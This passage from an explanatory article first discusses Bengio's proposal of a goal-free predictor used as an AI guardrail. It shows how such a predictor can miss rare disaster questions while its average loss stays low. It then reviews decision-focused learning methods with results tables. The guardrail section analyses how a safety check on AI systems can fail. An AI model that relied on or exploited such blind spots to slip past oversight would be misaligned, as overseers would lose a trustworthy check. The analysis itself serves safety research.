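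There is little evidence yet that the design works in practice. The 2026 paper gives requirements for labeling the data, but not a finished algorithm, and leaves empirical tests to later work. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt that the design is technically sound and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) treats the design as one layer alongside independent verification and operational controls.

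### Errors in the few places that matter

A predictor with no goal can still be wrong where errors do the most harm. Suppose a predictor used as a guardrail answers a million questions, and ten of them concern a disaster with a true chance of 50%. If it gives 1% for each of those ten and the true probability for the rest, its average extra log loss is only 0.000016 nats. Likewise, the altered cartpole model had a slightly better likelihood than the original but yielded little more than half the reward.

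Bengio and colleagues partly accept this point in the 2026 paper. They assume that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, and conclude that confident mistakes become rare. That conclusion concerns the average question, and some confident mistakes may remain after any finite amount of training. Their safety argument also does not cover harm from honest errors caused by too little data or computation. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* goes further by describing high confidence from such a system as something we can trust.

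The design also requires giving substantial weight to safety questions in training. If the ten questions had a tenth of the total weight, the same mistake would add 0.16 nats. So even this predictor depends on someone's judgment of what matters. But the weight affects only how much each question counts in training, and the best answer to every question is still the posterior probability. Weighting questions is therefore very different from rewarding an answer for the decision it leads to, and it suggests a way to combine the two kinds of objective.

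### Learning which errors to count

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, as in POPCORN,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pred}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the loss from decisions, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is usually squared error and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMet*, use the task differently, to learn how much each prediction error should count. Their prediction loss is

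$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pred}}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E\left[(f_\theta(x)-y)^\top\Lambda_\phi(x)\,(f_\theta(x)-y)\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction, $y$ the true values and $\Lambda_\phi(x)$ a table of weights that a second network produces. If the weights are 9 for the main road and 1 for a side road, an error of one minute on the main road counts as much as three minutes on the side road.

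Training alternates between fitting the predictor with the current weights and changing the weights in the direction that would improve the refitted predictor's decisions. The decision loss affects the predictor only through the weights.

If all the weights are positive, the loss is zero only when every prediction is right, and a flexible enough predictor still learns the average outcome in its original units. The weights depend on the features and not on the outcome, so they don't reward exaggerated predictions the way scoring only flood days does.

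Bansal and colleagues tested this on three problems: picking the best of 50 items with a straight-line predictor of a cubic curve, choosing two websites for advertisements, and choosing a stock portfolio. Decision quality is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Squared errors for the last two problems are in ten-thousandths.

| Training | Cubic: quality | Cubic: error | Websites: quality | Websites: error | Portfolio: quality | Portfolio: error |
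|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | −0.96 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Decision loss alone | 0.61 | 2.89 | 0.91 | 72 | 0.25 | 8,000 |
| Weighted sum, $\alpha=10$ | 0.62 | 2.41 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| TaskMet | 0.96 | 2.89 | 0.83 | 9.7 | 0.33 | 4.7 |

Training on decisions alone led to the best choice of websites, but its prediction error was about 17 times that of least squares. In the portfolio problem, its error was about 2,000 times that of least squares, and its decisions were worse too. TaskMet led to good decisions in all three problems, but the weighted sum did about as well in the website and portfolio problems. TaskMet's advantage was clearest in the cubic problem, where the weighted sum's results varied greatly from run to run.

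Predictions in the original units can still be inaccurate, as the cubic problem also shows. The curve is $y=10x^3-6.5x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its least-squares line has a slope of −0.5, so it picks the item with the lowest $x$, which is usually the worst one. Any upward slope would pick the item with the highest $x$, usually the best. A line with a barely positive slope would have an error of about 2.37, the same as predicting zero every time. TaskMet's predictions were in the original units, but their error was 2.89, which is worse than predicting zero and no better than the error from training on decisions alone.

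The learned weights can be informative, and a person can check whether they make sense. On cartpole with irrelevant numbers added to the state, TaskMet gave the most weight to the pole's angle and little to the irrelevant numbers. But training can be unstable, and if the weights collapse, the predictions may not recover.

### Steering with both gradients

*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that, during training on the website problem, the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as that of the decision loss, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Combining the two losses in a fixed weighted sum can therefore make decisions worse.

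Their method first shrinks or stretches both gradients to length 1, giving $u_{\mathrm{pred}}$ and $u_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The update then follows

$$g=m\,\frac{\alpha\,u_{\mathrm{pred}}+u_{\mathrm{dec}}}{\left\|\alpha\,u_{\mathrm{pred}}+u_{\mathrm{dec}}\right\|},\qquad \alpha=\left(1+e^{\,t-c}\right)^{-\kappa},$$

where $m$ is the geometric mean of the original lengths, $t$ counts passes through the data and $c$ is 50. With $\kappa=0$, $\alpha$ is always 1, so the update points halfway between the two gradients. With $\kappa=1$, the influence of the prediction loss falls to a half at pass 50 and below 1% by pass 55.

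For example, suppose the prediction gradient is (100, 0) and the decision gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). A small step against their sum, (99.4, 0.8), lowers the prediction loss but raises the decision loss. The direction halfway between the two gradients is proportional to (0.4, 0.8), and a small step against it lowers both losses. With $\kappa=0$, training provably approaches a point where no small change would improve both losses. There are usually many such points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training reaches.

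The table gives average regret over ten runs, on a scale where 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is a very bad one. The middle column shows the best of five fixed mixtures for each problem.

| Problem | Prediction loss | Decision loss | Best fixed mixture | Guided, $\kappa=0$ | Guided, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Packing, varied weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
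| Websites | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Websites, 500 fake targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.504 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty, so the ranking of the mixed methods is tentative. The best fixed mixture put 99% of the weight on the decision loss in the hardest website problem but 1% in the portfolio problem, which suggests that no single setting suits every task. Someone has to choose the balance by testing, as with the weights in the wind forecasts.

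Phasing out the prediction loss made almost no difference to regret, so there was little reason to drop it late in training in these problems. But regret doesn't measure forecast accuracy. If people have to read the forecasts, developers could choose the largest prediction error they can accept and minimize the decision loss within that limit.
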